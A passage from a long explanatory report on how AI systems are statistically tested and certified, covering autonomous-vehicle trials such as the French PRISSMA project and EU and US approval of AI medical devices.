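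Results from several images of one patient tend to be correlated, as do results from several missions on one day with one crew, so they provide less information than the same number of independent results. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes a model for military trials that treats each day's deviation from the average as random, so that the results also apply to days without tests. Tests of language models have the same problem. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents break EU law, uses 600 requests derived from only 60 originals and corrects the standard error for this. Bowyer and colleagues found that this kind of correction is unreliable in small tests.

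Public institutes have therefore moved towards models that represent the groups explicitly. The UK's AI Security Institute has published one called HiBayES, for results nested in repetitions, questions and subject areas. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, uses a similar approach to split the variation in scores by source and to estimate how hard each test item is. Such models use the data better, but they can't make data from ten fields as informative as data from a hundred.

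Repeated looks at the data cause a different error. Suppose a missile fails 9.5% of the time, which gives it a 5% chance of getting through a thirty-firing test without a failure. If its maker can start a new series after each unsuccessful one, and the repairs in between achieve nothing, the chance of at least one clean series in five attempts is 23%. Readers of a report that mentions only the last series can't tell that earlier ones failed. The assessor can prevent this by fixing the number of cases in advance, or by planning the interim looks and demanding stronger evidence at each. Choosing the best of several systems has a similar effect. The X-ray program with 78% was the best of seven, and the best score in a group is usually partly due to luck.

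A good overall result is also weak evidence of how well a system performs in rare subgroups. If nine of the 72 cancers were in patients under 50 and the program found seven of them, its sensitivity in that group would again be 78%, but the interval would run from 45% to 94%. The assessor has to decide before the test which groups matter and recruit enough patients from each.

Finally, the system may change before the test is over. Nessler and colleagues point out that any update can make a model better or worse, and only a new statistical test can show which. The fleet of 100 cars drives about 1.8 million miles a month. If the maker updates the software monthly, each version drives enough miles to show that it matches the human crash rate, provided it has no crashes, but less than 1% of the miles needed to show the same for deaths. Adding up miles across versions assumes that the updates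 left the failure rate unchanged. Some statistical models assume instead that software improves as engineers fix its faults, and extrapolate the trend. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), these models occasionally make seriously wrong predictions and are especially problematic for highly reliable software.

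### Counting near misses

Because deaths are too rare to count, testers can count more frequent events, such as near misses. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The interval around that rate is roughly 2% to 5%, which is precise enough to be useful. Finding no deaths in the same 500 scenarios would prove almost nothing about the death rate.

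Using near misses to estimate deaths assumes that the two rise and fall together. Americans had about 174 reported crashes for every road death in 2013, but that ratio reflects how humans drive, and nobody knows the ratio for self-driving cars until the deaths have happened. A car that avoids other cars very well but doesn't recognise a person lying on the road could have far fewer crashes and just as many deaths.

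### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling means drawing extra cases from critical regions and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 1,000. A tester simulates 1,000 trips, half of them with a cut-in. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as only 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a crash. If the tester sees ten such crashes and no others, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.002 / 1,000, or two crashes per 100,000 trips. Ordinary sampling could not have measured such a low rate with only 1,000 trips.

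The weak part of this estimate is the other 500 trips. By the 3/n rule, 500 ordinary trips without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to 0.6%, which is 300 times the estimate. The tester must therefore already know roughly where the crashes happen.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling in a test designed for third parties. The simulator reproduces normal traffic from recorded driving, identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash at each critical moment, and makes that vehicle behave dangerously more often than it normally would. It judges which moments are critical using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. This is a sensible approximation, but situations that are easy for people and hard for the software get little extra testing. The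 paper cites a finding that more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

They add a separate test of basic skills for this reason. It rests on a different assumption, that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, with "similar" defined more narrowly for harder cases. Nessler and colleagues' warning that a network can fail on an input surrounded by others it handles well applies to this assumption. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports an example from a trial of the method. The open-source driving system Autoware.Universe got stuck at a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. In unprotected left turns, the system crashed in 2.6% of runs. A tester who made only 36 random runs would have had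 a 39% chance of seeing no crash.

In the same trial, about 3,500 simulated laps gave an estimated rate of one crash per 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The difference is so large that about 1,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would probably have revealed it too. The result doesn't show how well the method works for a car that crashes about as rarely as people do, three times per million miles, which is harder to test.

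Reweighting also requires the assessor to know how often each situation occurs on real roads. Zhao and colleagues explain that a tester who has covered every scenario on a list can't calculate the remaining risk without these frequencies. Finding many faults doesn't establish the remaining risk either. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so fixing them would hardly have made the systems more reliable.

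### Using what the assessor already believes

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include earlier knowledge by describing which failure rates seem plausible before the test (the prior) and updating this with the results. Suppose the army counts 100 successful firings of the missile's predecessor as though they were firings of the new one, and otherwise treats all failure rates as equally likely. Thirty successful firings of the new missile then give a 95% upper limit of 2.3% on its failure rate, instead of 9.5%. Almost all of the improvement comes from the assumption that the two missiles are alike.

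An assessor who wants to avoid such assumptions can choose a prior meant to express ignorance, but different priors of this kind give different results. After thirty successes and no failures, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 3.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.6%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that assessors should therefore state what they actually know, and that deliberate pessimism can backfire when others use the figure in later calculations. For vehicles, Zhao and colleagues favour a more cautious variant in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence supports, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits it. They concede that finding suitable priors for autonomous vehicles remains an open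 problem.

### Comparing the system with people

In medicine, a test can need fewer cases if it compares a program with people on the same ones. When a radiologist and a program read the same X-rays, a hard image is hard for both, so much of the random variation cancels out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons for AI tests in general. The result of a comparison with people applies only to readers like those in the test, so a program that beats trainees may not beat specialists.

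A self-driving car and a human driver can't be tested on the same million miles of traffic. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. With 5 billion miles, the chance is 50%. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles. The distance would be shorter if society agreed to accept a car that might be slightly worse than human drivers.

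The human benchmark is uncertain too. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and people don't report all their crashes. Crash records from robotaxi fleets now supply some of the miles a test needs, but only after somebody has allowed the cars on the road. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that concentrations of risk matter as well as averages, for instance when a technology shifts risk from one group to another. A fleet could reduce total deaths by saving many drivers, yet kill more pedestrians.

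French assessors call the comparison with people *globalement au moins équivalent* (at least equivalent overall). Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes*, suggest it as a possible strategy for automated road transport, but consider an exact proof of safety illusory. They argue that the mathematical methods for handling an endless variety of road situations need assumptions very restrictive compared with reality. They would also use evidence about how the developers worked.

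### Limiting the domain

The maker can also restrict where and when the system operates. The Autoware trial covered only city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain. Such limits reduce the kinds of situation and the small subgroups to sample, so a random sample is more likely to contain the situations that matter.

The 3/n rule still applies in a restricted domain, because it doesn't depend on the domain's size. Demonstrating a limit of one death per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles, whether the vehicle drives on a single street or across a whole country. Restricting the domain shortens the test only if it makes a higher failure rate acceptable, for instance because a collision at walking pace rarely kills anyone. If the vehicle has to match human drivers, a quiet domain can make the test longer, since people have fewer serious accidents there too. The result holds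 only while the vehicle stays inside its limits, so the assessor also has to test whether it detects when conditions go outside them, for example when it starts to rain.

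## Testing in simulation, on test tracks and in the real environment

Many of the situations that matter most in a safety test are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to try out on the public. Testers therefore recreate them in software, with real equipment in artificial surroundings, or on a closed site, then check the results in the real setting. The French research project PRISSMA tried all of these methods on automated road vehicles between April 2021 and April 2024, and most of the evidence below comes from its reports.

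### From software to the street

Suppose a delivery robot has to stop for people. On LNE's Simulation platform, the robot exists only as a model, and its software decides whether to stop based on computer-generated sensor data. The tester can try several million variations of the surroundings and repeat any of them exactly. These can include changes in weather, noise and lighting, according to agrifoodTEF's *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)*. But LNE points out that testing a modelled robot covers only the algorithm, not the control loop or the time the robot needs to process its data. If the real processor takes 0.3 seconds longer than the simulation assumes, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 60 centimetres before it brakes.

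LNE's Immersion platform is for hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the real device runs in simulated surroundings. A robot stands in front of a 300° screen that shows a simulated street. A motion-capture system tracks its movements, and a virtual copy repeats them in the simulator. The tester can measure how quickly the robot reacts and whether its processor and battery cope. However, the robot's camera is filming a screen, so its images depend on the screen's brightness and resolution. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, would measure the distance to the screen rather than to the pedestrian shown on it, so the tester has to supply artificial lidar data.

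The Action platform is entirely physical. It has a climatic chamber, cameras that track the robot, and modules based on designs from the US standards institute NIST, with rough ground, mazes, door handles and valves. Tests there can show that a wheel slips or that a robot fails in the cold or the dark. They are repeatable, but somebody has to set up each variation by hand, so a laboratory can run far fewer tests than in simulation.

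Testing on a real pavement exposes the system to situations the tester didn't think of, but the tester loses control over what happens and often has no exact record of it.

### Building the scenarios

A scenario is a short sequence of events with a defined starting point, such as a cyclist crossing in front of a car. PRISSMA's method for producing scenarios, which Arbaretier and colleagues describe, begins with a shared vocabulary for the domain under six headings: the physical road, the type of area, weather and light, traffic, digital infrastructure, and operating limits such as speed. Each heading is divided into finer items until a tester can measure or describe them. Because the same vocabulary describes both the maker's operational design domain and the actual route, the tester can compare them and find where the route exceeds what the vehicle can handle. The tester then divides the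 route into sections that each present the same kinds of situation throughout.

For each section, the testers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. In one of PRISSMA's examples, a car turns at a junction on a green light while a cyclist, hidden behind a lorry, rides out without giving way. A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as 20 to 50 km/h for the car and 10 to 25 km/h for the cyclist. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example 35 km/h for the car and 18 km/h for the cyclist, on a dry road at noon. Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios, too many to run on a test track, though it might be possible in a simulator.

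Nominal scenarios test whether the car can handle ordinary driving. Critical scenarios come from accidents, near misses and known weaknesses of the AI, such as a camera blinded by low sun. The testers write down what the car should do in each scenario, then choose between simulation, track and road depending on how dangerous the scenario is and how easily they can stage it.

Test runs are most informative near the system's limits. UTAC, a French vehicle-testing company, identified the factors that affected a prototype's performance, estimated the limit for each and concentrated its runs near those limits. If a system copes up to 70 km/h, runs at 60 to 80 km/h are more useful than runs at 30 km/h. The resulting failure rate is a poor guide to how often the system would fail in normal driving. *Carrying out the second evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*, by Piperno, Dessaint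 and colleagues, lists ten very severe runs towards a parked car. The prototype failed five of these, but succeeded in more than 90% of all the runs UTAC did.

### Scoring and coverage

Some pass criteria are formulas. For its road trial, PRISSMA took them from the EU regulation on automated driving systems, as Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues, in *POC implementation in real conditions*, explain. A vehicle that turns across oncoming traffic must leave the other driver enough time to react and brake:

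minimum time to collision = v / (2 × 3 m/s²) + 1.5 s

Here v is the speed of the oncoming vehicle, 3 m/s² is the hardest braking expected of it under the rule, and 1.5 seconds is the reaction time. For an oncoming car at 50 km/h, the minimum is 3.8 seconds, or about 53 metres. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and the vehicle can't avoid a collision, it must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Other criteria require judgement, for example that the vehicle "maintains a stable motion" inside its lane.

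A library of scenarios lets testers link each result to a requirement and check that they have run every scenario in at least one setting. This can't show that the library is complete, and Arbaretier and colleagues call proof of coverage a major unsolved problem. Regulators are still working on it too. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents from the UN's vehicle-regulation groups, reports a European Commission proposal of April 2026 for guidance on a draft UN regulation. Under the proposal, assessors would judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and the traffic rules in combination. A footnote acknowledges that none of the four is enough alone.

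Another Commission proposal from the same meeting would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, including tests at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain. The tests would have to stay within what the simulation tools can do, so someone has to establish the tools' limits.

### Checking the simulator

Some of the systems in PRISSMA performed exceptionally well in simulation and then failed in reality. Arbaretier and colleagues don't name them, but one of the project's experiments shows how a simulator can give misleading results. LNE and Cerema, a French public agency that works on transport, tested whether a pedestrian detector would get the same score on different versions of the same scene. They used YOLOv3, a common object-detection program, only to compare the scenes.

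They first filmed 100 differently dressed pedestrians in a mock street inside Cerema's fog chamber. Each pedestrian walked the same path twice in clear air, in medium fog (visibility 23 metres) and in dense fog (10 metres). The researchers then added digital fog to the clear videos, and separately rebuilt the whole scene in LNE's simulator with 36 virtual people. Finally, for a hardware-in-the-loop version, they replayed both the chamber videos and the simulated ones in front of a real camera. The detector's score combines precision and sensitivity over all thresholds, with 1 as the best possible result:

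| Version of the scene | Clear air | Medium fog | Dense fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filmed in the fog chamber | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Fully simulated | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Filmed in clear air, digital fog added | – | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Simulated, replayed to a real camera | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Filmed, replayed to a real camera | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The detector's average results in the full simulation were close to those in the fog chamber in clear air and medium fog. In dense fog the simulation was too easy, which is more dangerous than being too hard because a detector could pass in simulation and fail outside it. The similar averages also don't prove that the detector made the same mistakes in both versions, and the two versions showed different people.

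The detector missed the pedestrian in about three quarters of the images from the replayed chamber videos, even though these should have been the most realistic of the artificial versions because they combined real scenes with a real camera. Piperno and colleagues blame the projection equipment, whose limited brightness range left parts of the picture overexposed and others too dark. The real hardware therefore introduced a source of error that the pure simulation didn't have.

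A simple check of the images would not have revealed this problem. The researchers also measured contrast, the difference in brightness between a light and a dark patch divided by the brightness of the light one. In medium fog, it was 0.30 in the chamber, 0.25 in the replayed videos and 0.19 in the full simulation. By this measure, the replayed videos were the better copy, even though the detector could barely detect anything in them. Piperno and colleagues conclude that a simulator needs checking with an AI system as well as with physical measurements. Even then, a check with one detector may not hold for another, which could be sensitive to different flaws in the images.

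*Proofs-of-concept final report* (Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues) presents a method that combines several criteria into one fidelity score for synthetic images and allows for uncertainty and for conflicts between the criteria. Testers can check simulated movement by driving the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and comparing the two paths. On one PRISSMA track, a satellite and inertial unit located the vehicle to about a centimetre, 100 times a second. To calculate the root-mean-square error, a common measure of the difference between the paths, the tester squares the distance between the real and simulated positions at each moment, averages the squares and takes the square root. This error can be small even when the positions differ by half a metre at the moment of braking, so the tester should also compare stopping points and minimum distances.

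A simulator must also give repeatable results. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic, or several processes running at once, can make two supposedly identical runs produce different outcomes. The tester has to measure this variation before attributing a difference in results to the vehicle.

The same applies to learned simulators, often called world models. A conventional simulator calculates a scene from three-dimensional models and physical rules. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate what the sensors would receive next, given what the vehicle does. It can produce lifelike scenes without anyone building them by hand, but it may be least reliable in rare situations because its training data contains few examples of them. It also doesn't necessarily store where each pedestrian is, so the tester may lack the ground truth that a conventional simulator provides automatically.

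PRISSMA's researchers ran into a related problem when they used generative AI to make synthetic road images look more realistic. In one example from Gruyer and colleagues, the AI kept the fog but removed the raindrops, so anyone using the image to test a system in rain would have tested it in different conditions.

### PRISSMA's four steps

PRISSMA covered more than cars. French law treats an automated transport service as one system, including the vehicles, the control room and roadside equipment such as connected traffic lights. The project assumed that the AI had finished learning and always gave the same output for the same input.

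Its method has four steps:

1. The maker or customer describes the system, its sensors and its operational design domain. The assessors propose the scenarios, the data to record, the metrics and the pass thresholds.
2. The assessors run scenarios on a closed site that resembles the final environment. A driving robot can make the runs repeatable.
3. They repeat the work in a digital copy of that site, where they add critical scenarios and bad weather.
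4. They test the system in the environment where it will operate, and can add virtual objects to the real sensor data.

Testing on the closed track comes before simulation because the track measurements show whether the digital copy is accurate. The project also recommends assessing the arrangements for maintenance and updates.

### What happened on the tracks

The research institute Inria tested a method that combines real driving with simulated traffic. Its automated Renault Zoé drove through the mock streets of Transpolis, a French test site, while software inserted virtual cars and pedestrians into its lidar data. The Zoé reacted to them as if they were real, so the team could stage likely collisions without endangering anybody. In 20 runs, it never hit a car coming from the right at a junction. It hit an oncoming car that was overtaking in six of 20 runs, and it failed in ten of 20 when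 a faster car approached from behind.

Piperno and colleagues' published log shows that those last ten collisions all happened on the first day and the ten runs without a collision all on the second, although the team kept its settings constant. If the runs had been independent, the chance of such a clean split would have been about 1 in 92,000, so something must have differed between the days. The Zoé's internal map of its surroundings doesn't explain the collisions either, since it tended to match the reference map slightly better in the runs that ended in a collision.

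In another scenario, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a virtual bus. With a virtual pedestrian, the car had four collisions in 21 runs, according to the log. With a physical dummy, the team reported a "collision rate" of 48%, but in all ten of these failures the log records that the safety driver braked by hand. Piperno and colleagues consider the car's behaviour similar in both versions. The results can't confirm this, because one count is of collisions and the other is of interventions. Even if the counts were comparable, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

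Such small numbers were a general problem, and Arbaretier and colleagues warn that they often don't support statistically significant conclusions. UTAC's severe runs included two towards a parked car at 60 km/h that differed only in whether a pedestrian stood beside it. The prototype failed the run without the pedestrian and passed the other. Each was run only once, so the difference could be due to the pedestrian or to chance.

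Track tests also cover too few kinds of people, since they usually use one standard dummy. LNE and Cerema calculated from their fog-chamber videos that a detector's score can shift by more than 16% depending on which single pedestrian is used, and that averaging over 15 pedestrians reduces the variation to about 5%. People carrying large objects were harder to detect, which lowered the score in clear air from 0.93 to 0.83.

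Transpolis wanted to test whether an automated shuttle could read traffic lights, but couldn't find a mature system that it was allowed to examine, so it used Openpilot, an American driver-assistance program, in its experimental mode. In 20 recorded trials, the car handled the lights properly once. In the others, it stopped at the road marking and then crossed, whether the light was red or green. The team then gave its videos to another program, trained on 2,097 pictures. In a one-minute video with a fixed view of a traffic light, this program recognised every green frame, 46% of the red ones and none of the yellow ones. It gave identical results when the team ran one clip five times, which shows that a system can be consistent and still be wrong.

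Transpolis was also concerned that the AI may learn the track if makers develop their vehicles on the same tracks used for official tests. UTAC addresses this by adding partly random tests, such as pedestrian crossings whose details the maker can't know in advance.

### The road trial in Paris

For the last step, PRISSMA used a Range Rover Evoque that the car-parts company Valeo had modified to drive itself in dense city traffic. Its 2.5 km route linked the Austerlitz, Lyon and Bercy railway stations. The assessors treated the vehicle as a black box. They didn't know its hardware or software, and Valeo gave them only a record of when it was driving itself. They added two dashboard cameras and a GPS logger, and used video from equipment along the route. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, partly because the assessors expected some of the route to lie outside the vehicle's operational design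 domain.

The assessors chose 15 scenarios in advance and matched them to sections of the route. They couldn't make these scenarios happen, so they recorded ordinary driving and searched the videos afterwards. They discarded periods of manual driving, noted every stop and slowdown, matched the remaining events to the scenarios and scored each one against the EU criteria. They couldn't use some of the video because the record of the driving mode was missing.

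The car drove for 8 hours and 48 minutes, 79% of it in automated mode. The assessors selected 35 events from the drive, an average of just over two per scenario. They could have analysed more, but reviewing the videos by hand took too long. By the 3/n rule, a dangerous event that never occurred in those seven automated hours could still be happening as often as once every 2.3 hours.

The trial only partly reached the dry-run phase, in which a transport service operates without passengers before it opens. The trial was meant to test the assessment method, not Valeo's car, and the public version of the report omits the car's results. Outsiders can therefore see how the assessors worked but not whether their method distinguishes good vehicles from bad ones.

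The Paris transport operator RATP ran a second trial on the same route, with roadside cameras meant to warn a control room. Over three weeks in late 2023, staff confirmed 148 of 151 traffic-jam alarms but only 19 of 29 obstacle alarms. At one corner, lamplight reflected on the wet road set off the obstacle alarm whenever it rained. A simulator would have produced this fault only if its designers had modelled those reflections. RATP checked only the alarms the cameras raised, so the figures do not show how many obstacles the cameras missed.

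Jonville and colleagues recommend choosing the measuring instruments much earlier, testing subsystems such as braking before the whole vehicle, and automating the video analysis. They also suggest having a driving-test examiner ride as a passenger. They could not say how much data an assessment needs, what success rate would make a vehicle acceptable, or who should decide that rate. In PRISSMA's first step, assessors set pass thresholds before testing, but the project ended without an agreed way to choose them or a rule for when to stop testing.

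## Medicine: how devices are reviewed before sale

By law, a notified body in the EU or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the US decides whether the evidence for a medical device is good enough. The maker produces the evidence or pays a hospital or research company to produce it. The reviewers read it and ask questions, but they don't normally run the product on patients or images of their own.

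Take an imaginary program that marks possible lung cancers on adults' chest X-rays for a radiologist to check.

### The European route

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the maker first works out the program's risk class: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb or III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed lung cancer can kill, so a literal reading of the rule would put the program in class III. In practice, chest X-ray programs are mostly in IIa or IIb, on the argument that a radiologist looks at every image. The class matters because the maker of class I software signs its own declaration and no outsider reads the file.

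The maker then writes the technical file. It contains the intended purpose, the instructions for use, the design, the risk analysis, the results of software tests and a plan for monitoring the program after sale (the subject of the next section).

The clinical evaluation is the part of the file that deals with patients. EU guidance on medical software divides it into three questions. The first is whether what the program reports is related to the disease, which can be shown from the literature for shadows on a lung. The second is whether the program processes its inputs correctly and reliably. The third is whether it gives clinically useful results for the intended patients when used by the intended users. The maker can answer the third question with a new trial, old X-rays from hospital archives, published studies, or data on another device that it can show is equivalent.

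The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the file, and a clinically qualified person judges the clinical evaluation. It can demand further tests. For classes IIa and IIb, it reviews the file of only one representative product for each category or group of devices. A company with ten similar products may therefore get some of them certified based on the file for another, though a company with a single product will have that product's file read.

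If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years and audits the maker at least once a year. The maker then applies the CE marking and can sell the program throughout the EU. A hospital has to ask the maker for the evidence, since the MDR requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III devices and implants.

### The American route

In the US, the same program would probably go through the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the law on medical devices. The maker picks a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and argues that its own product is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

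For a program that marks suspicious areas, the evidence usually includes a reader study, in which radiologists read a set of archived X-rays with and without the program. Here too the maker chooses the images, recruits the readers and analyses the data. FDA staff examine the protocol and the results, and often ask for more, such as separate results for each scanner brand. Unlike a notified body, the FDA generally doesn't inspect the maker's quality system before it clears a 510(k) device. It does publish a summary of each clearance, which is why nearly all research on clearance files is about American ones.

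When no predicate exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route and show directly that the device is safe and effective. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that checks CT scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. The evidence included a retrospective study of 300 scans. The decision created a new category of device, with its own requirements, that later alerting programs could enter through the 510(k) route. Few AI products go through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

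Critics of the 510(k) route object that it creates a chain in which each product can become the predicate for the next. Suppose reviewers treat a sensitivity two percentage points below the predicate's as equivalent because a small study can't distinguish the two. After five such steps, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% without any single decision looking unreasonable. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, make the related point that if the evidence for the first device in a chain was weak, later devices inherit that weakness.

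### Three out of 1,357

The figure in the paper's title needs some explanation. The researchers took every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and looked for clinical trials in two ways. A program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries, and an automated search of PubMed, the main database of medical papers, combined device and company names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Reviewers then read the registry entries.

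| | Devices | Share of all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

An outcome counted as patient-centred only if it was the trial's primary endpoint and directly concerned survival, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another substitute as their primary endpoint, and three measured processes such as workflow.

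The method is bound to miss trials. A summary can't contain the registration number of a trial that starts after clearance, and not all summaries were accessible in full. Abulibdeh and colleagues also didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. They acknowledge these limits, yet elsewhere in the paper they write of 1,323 devices with "no registered trials at all", when they had only failed to find a link to one. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't show that AI products are worse tested than other devices, such as new ultrasound scanners.

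The denominator is also a problem. Of the 1,357 devices, 1,059 are for radiology, and these include programs that sharpen noisy scans or outline organs before radiotherapy. Hardly anyone would ask for a mortality trial of an outlining tool. The researchers did not sort all the devices by risk class or by how independently they act, so the number that should have an outcome trial is unknown, though it is surely more than three and fewer than 1,357.

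Their description of the 34 trials is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on having found every trial. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and another 16 enrolled 100 to 500. A group of 500 patients would include about seven lung cancers at the 1.4% prevalence in the earlier chest X-ray comparison. If a program found six of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 49% or as high as 97%. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup, and only three reported them by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

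Another audit, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025), checked the public summaries of 903 devices authorised by August 2024 for clinical performance studies. It found at least one for 56% of the devices, while the summaries for another 24% stated that the maker had done none. Only 8% of the studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers set up the study before enrolling patients, and 2% were randomised. The confidential files may contain studies that the summaries omit, but a hospital comparing two products can read only the summaries.

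Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of these within a year of clearance. The reason for a recall can be anything from a labelling error to a dangerous fault, so the recall rate is a rough indicator at best.

### Is accuracy enough?

Makers and some regulators would reply that people who demand outcome trials misunderstand what a diagnostic device does. The program shows a radiologist where to look but doesn't treat the patient. Whether the patient lives longer depends on the biopsy, the surgeon and the drugs, all of which other people have tested. In their view, if early treatment of lung cancer works, a program that finds more early lung cancers must help. A trial to prove it would take years, and by then the maker would have replaced the version on trial.

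The argument holds only if the additional cases are of the same kind as those in the treatment trials. A program may instead find mainly tiny, slow-growing tumours that would never have caused problems. Doctors must also act on the program's output, and the harm from additional false alarms must be smaller than the benefit.

Heart scans are a useful example because trials exist for the scan but not for the AI. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that measures plaque, the fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, on CT scans. In SCOT-HEART, a trial of CT scanning in 4,146 patients with chest pain, 6.6% of those whose doctors used CT died of heart disease or had a heart attack within ten years, compared with 8.2% of the others. The benefit, which sensitivity figures could not have shown, apparently came from preventive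 drugs, since patients in the CT group didn't have more stents or bypasses.

Software that reads the same scans more or less inherits this evidence if it only makes the same measurements faster, because proof that it measures correctly then seems enough. In one study, experts needed a mean of 25.7 minutes per patient to measure plaque by hand and a program needed 5.7 seconds, with excellent agreement between them. But other studies found poor agreement between experts and AI on which plaques are high-risk (a kappa of 0.17 to 0.26), and three small comparisons found that different companies' programs gave systematically different measurements for the same patients. A treatment threshold worked out with one program may therefore select different patients when used with another. Qin and colleagues, who also searched trial registries, found no randomised trial of AI plaque analysis that had reported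 clinical endpoints, though one, TRANSFORM, was recruiting. They read many of the studies only as abstracts.

So the reply holds for programs that do an existing job faster or more consistently, provided the accuracy test is good, but not for programs that introduce a new measurement, find milder disease or change who gets treated. The imaginary lung cancer program could be either kind. If it only moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the pile, a hospital can judge it mostly by accuracy and waiting times. If it detects nodules that radiologists don't see, someone has to find out what happens to the people who have them.

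Poor accuracy can also be enough to reject a product without a mortality trial. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, a sepsis warning model made by the software company Epic and used by more than half of American hospitals missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

Outcome trials also need to be larger than reformers tend to assume. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose compulsory trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. At SCOT-HEART's event rates, a trial of 2,000 patients would have had only about a 28% chance of a statistically significant result.

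### One device, two laws

From August 2028, European reviewers will have to check AI devices against the AI Act as well as the MDR. Both checks will take place within the MDR procedure, although makers call this double certification. The maker can keep a single technical file and one quality system, and the notified body that checks the device also checks the AI, if it has the necessary competence. Notified bodies for devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A later section covers whether enough of them will be ready.

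Device makers object to having to meet two sets of requirements. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe wanted the AI requirements for medical technology to apply only through the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests, the IVDR. It argued that both regulations already contain rigorous rules, and that the AI Act adds complexity and delay without raising standards.

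That is a fair description of risk management, which both laws require in much the same terms, but it is less convincing for training data. The AI Act requires makers to examine whether their datasets are representative and free of harmful bias, whereas the MDR has no rule specifically about training data. A careful notified body might still ask about it when assessing performance.

The legal dispute centred on two lists of product laws in an annex to the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, but reach those in Section B only through the product's own law, as for cars. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted to abolish Section A and move all its laws, including the MDR and IVDR, to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* explains. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the requirements of both the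 AI Act and the product laws in force. Talks failed on 28 April, but a week later the negotiators reached a deal that largely followed the Council's position. Medical devices stayed in Section A, while machinery moved to Section B, a change MedTech Europe attributes to sustained pressure from Germany.

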